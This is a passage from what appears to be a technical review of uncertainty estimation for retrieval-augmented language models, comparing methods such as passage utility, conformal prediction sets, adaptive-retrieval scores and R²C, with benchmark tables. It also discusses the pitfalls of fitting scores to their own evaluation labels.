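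Suppose the museum opened in 1902. If the guide leads the model to answer 1910, with $e = 0.95$, the guide's utility is (0 + 0.95)/2 = 0.475. If the model is given the roof page and answers 1902 from memory, with $e = 0.05$, the page's utility is (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525. A persuasive false passage and an irrelevant one therefore get similar training targets, both far below the 0.975 that a correct guide would get.

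The table shows AUROCs for detecting incorrect answers, averaged over the study's six question sets. P(true) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

| Answering model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | P(true) | Passage utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

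Passage utility's largest gains over semantic entropy came on questions about things that do not exist, where it scored 0.80 to 0.82 against 0.58 to 0.61. P(true) was clearly better in one case, Llama on TriviaQA, at 0.88 against 0.78. Utility scores were also useful for deciding which questions to decline. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model that answered only the 80% of questions with the highest utility was right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the 27-billion-parameter version answering everything.

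The predictor reads only the question and the passages, so it gives two answers to the same prompt, such as "1910" and "1921", the same score. In Lin and colleagues' terms, it measures uncertainty about a prompt rather than confidence in an answer. Taking the highest single score suits questions that one passage can answer, but it may fail when the answer needs facts from two.

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, discard passages that look unreliable. They use conformal prediction to set a retrieval-score threshold that about 90% of correct passages should pass. On ExpertQA, this filter raised the share of answers that a judge found consistent with the reference from 53.0% to 59.5%. On the financial questions of TAT-QA, it lowered the share from 65.3% to 49.7%. The search method often missed the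 right document there, and only 61.4% of questions kept any passage. A developer can measure what percentage of sample questions keep a passage before turning the filter on.

### Choosing by the size of the prediction set

*URAG* applies conformal prediction to the answers. The benchmark turns each open question into a multiple-choice one, with Gemini writing the wrong options. It then finds a set of options that should contain the right answer about 90% of the time, and a larger set means more uncertainty. Under one of its two rules, an option with probability $p$ enters the set if $1 - p$ is no higher than a threshold fixed on questions with known answers. If the threshold is 0.8 and the options 1902, 1910, 1921 and 1935 have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains 1902 and 1910.

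*URAG* argues against entropy because it depends on the sampling temperature, guarantees no error rate and ignores accuracy. Entropy does stay the same if 1902 and 1910 swap probabilities, but so does this prediction set. Set size reflects accuracy only through the threshold, which becomes more lenient when a system is often confidently wrong. Set size is therefore better for comparing whole systems than for flagging single answers.

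Average set size can differ even when accuracy is the same. With Llama-3.1-8B on the CRAG questions, the retrieval methods RAPTOR and REPLUG each got 67% right, but their sets contained an average of 2.32 and 3.72 options, respectively. On health questions, the simplest form of retrieval improved accuracy from 45% to 54% without shrinking the sets (2.62 options before, 2.65 after). It is uncertain how far these results apply to free-form answers, because a model given four options doesn't have to produce the right answer, such as a year, itself.

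### Choosing by the effect on retrieval

Evaluators have also judged a score by the decisions it improves. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 27 uncertainty scores and eight purpose-built systems as ways of deciding when to search. To test each uncertainty score, they had Llama-3.1-8B first answer without retrieval. A classifier trained on labeled questions then used the score to decide whether to retrieve. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer, with the average number of searches per question in parentheses.

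| Question set | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Sum of eigenvalues | Mean token entropy | Best purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 (0.81) | 49.8 (0.88) | 49.6 (0.98) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.4 (1.00) | 31.4 (0.95) | 29.8 (2.14) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 (0.26) | 65.0 (0.30) | 66.6 (2.06) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 (0.91) | 41.0 (0.99) | 43.8 (3.45) |
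| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 (0.98) | 37.8 (0.93) | 45.6 (2.92) |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores match the purpose-built systems on questions that need several facts. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA the scores trail those systems by about 7 points, probably because one search is not enough.

Which score was best also depended on what was measured. Scores based on sample agreement ranked highest for final answers, while scores based on token probabilities were better at identifying what the model already knew. On SQuAD, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 for identifying what the model knew, and the sum of eigenvalues had 0.57, yet the system answered 31.4% of questions correctly with either score. It retrieved passages for nearly every question in both cases, so the difference in AUROC could hardly affect the answers.

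Dhole made a similar comparison on 2WikiMultiHopQA with an older GPT-3 model. In a first run on about 25 questions, eccentricity, which measures how far sampled answers lie from their common center, did best, with an F1 score of 0.605 compared with 0.552 for always retrieving. In three runs on 75 questions, always retrieving averaged 0.581 and eccentricity 0.561. The early lead was probably due to chance, made more likely by picking the best of several uncertainty scores on a tiny sample. Eccentricity still needed fewer searches, about 2.2 per question instead of 4.6.

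### What each choice requires

| Choice | Token probabilities | Several sampled answers | Extra models | Labeled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANQ, long answers | With and without passages | No | AlignScore and a claim splitter | About 300 claims |
| FRANQ, short answers | Optional | Yes | AlignScore and an entailment model | About 120 answers |
| RAUQ variants | Yes, plus attention weights | No | None | To set $\alpha$ |
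| CRUX | Optional | 20 | Entailment model | To train its network |
| Passage utility | No | No | Small trained predictor | For each model and task |
| Prediction-set size | For every option | No | A writer of wrong options | To set the threshold |
| Retrieval by token entropy | Yes | No | None | To train the classifier |
| Retrieval by sample agreement | No | Yes | Sometimes an entailment model | To set the threshold |

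"Optional" means that a method can use the share of samples in each group of answers, as in discrete semantic entropy. The labeled-data figures for FRANQ are the numbers of examples beyond which Fadeeva and colleagues found that adding more didn't help.

Published figures for running time and model calls can be misleading. Fadeeva and colleagues report that perplexity adds under 0.1 seconds to a 2.2-second answer, AlignScore 0.5 seconds and FRANQ 1.7 seconds. They describe these as times for short answers, but they list no time for any sampling method, and FRANQ's short-answer version depends on two. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results, the number of model calls for each uncertainty score is one plus the number of searches, which seems to leave out the extra answers that agreement scores have to sample. The claim that uncertainty scores need several times less computation than the purpose-built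 systems is therefore well supported for token entropy but not for sample agreement.

When an interface returns only text, a developer cannot compute perplexity, token entropy, Parametric Knowledge or anything based on attention, and so cannot use *INTRYGUE* or *LUMINA* either. Even an interface that gives probabilities for the tokens it generates may not be enough for Parametric Knowledge, which has to score an existing answer under a different prompt. With text alone, the developer can still use discrete semantic entropy, sample agreement, CRUX, passage utility, embedding distances, entailment checks and judge models. For prediction sets, the developer could ask the model the multiple-choice question many times and use the share of answers each option receives, though this requires extra sampling.

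Sampling takes a lot of computation when a model searches several times before it answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) offers a text-only score for such systems, called R²C. The method returns to a random step in the model's reasoning and has the model rephrase a search query, reconsider its earlier evidence or check its final answer. The confidence is the share of these altered runs that reach the original answer. If eight of ten still give 1902, the confidence is 0.8. R²C averaged an AUROC of about 0.82 over five systems, and with about three runs it did as well as other methods did with ten. Soudani and colleagues suggest that this is because the altered runs consult a wider range of documents, 25 different ones per score compared with 16 for ordinary resampling.

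### Fitting a score to its own labels

Researchers can make almost any score look like the right choice by fitting it to the labels they will use to test it. Hajji and colleagues chose RAUQ's $\alpha$ to maximize AUROC on the same benchmarks they used to compare it with other scores, most of which had no parameters to adjust. Fadeeva and colleagues selected FRANQ's components by their performance on the tasks in the study, and changed one component for the test with corrupted passages. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata used the same judge model to label their training and test answers, so the predictor could learn the judge's labeling tendencies as well as the usefulness of passages. When they based the ranking part of the training on entailment alone, the average AUROC for Gemma2-9B fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

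The defense of fitting a score to labels is that the best score depends on the purpose. AlignScore and Parametric Knowledge, for example, swapped ranks when the label changed from faithfulness to truth. On this view, developers should fit a score to labels, provided that the labels come from the intended use. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's result would then support their approach, because they wanted to predict correct answers and training on correctness helped.

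The defense is sound, but a developer with a new system may have no labels yet. FRANQ's results suggest that a few hundred may be enough to fit a score, but they contain few errors when errors are rare. If 6% of claims are false, 300 claims include about 18 false ones, and the developer has to set some of those aside for testing.

Labels borrowed from another task are only a partial substitute for labels from the task itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained their retrieval classifiers on one question set and tested them on another, for every pair of sets. The share of correct final answers usually fell by less than 4%. But the classifiers became noticeably worse at identifying which questions the model could answer without retrieval, and they tended to trigger more searches than necessary.
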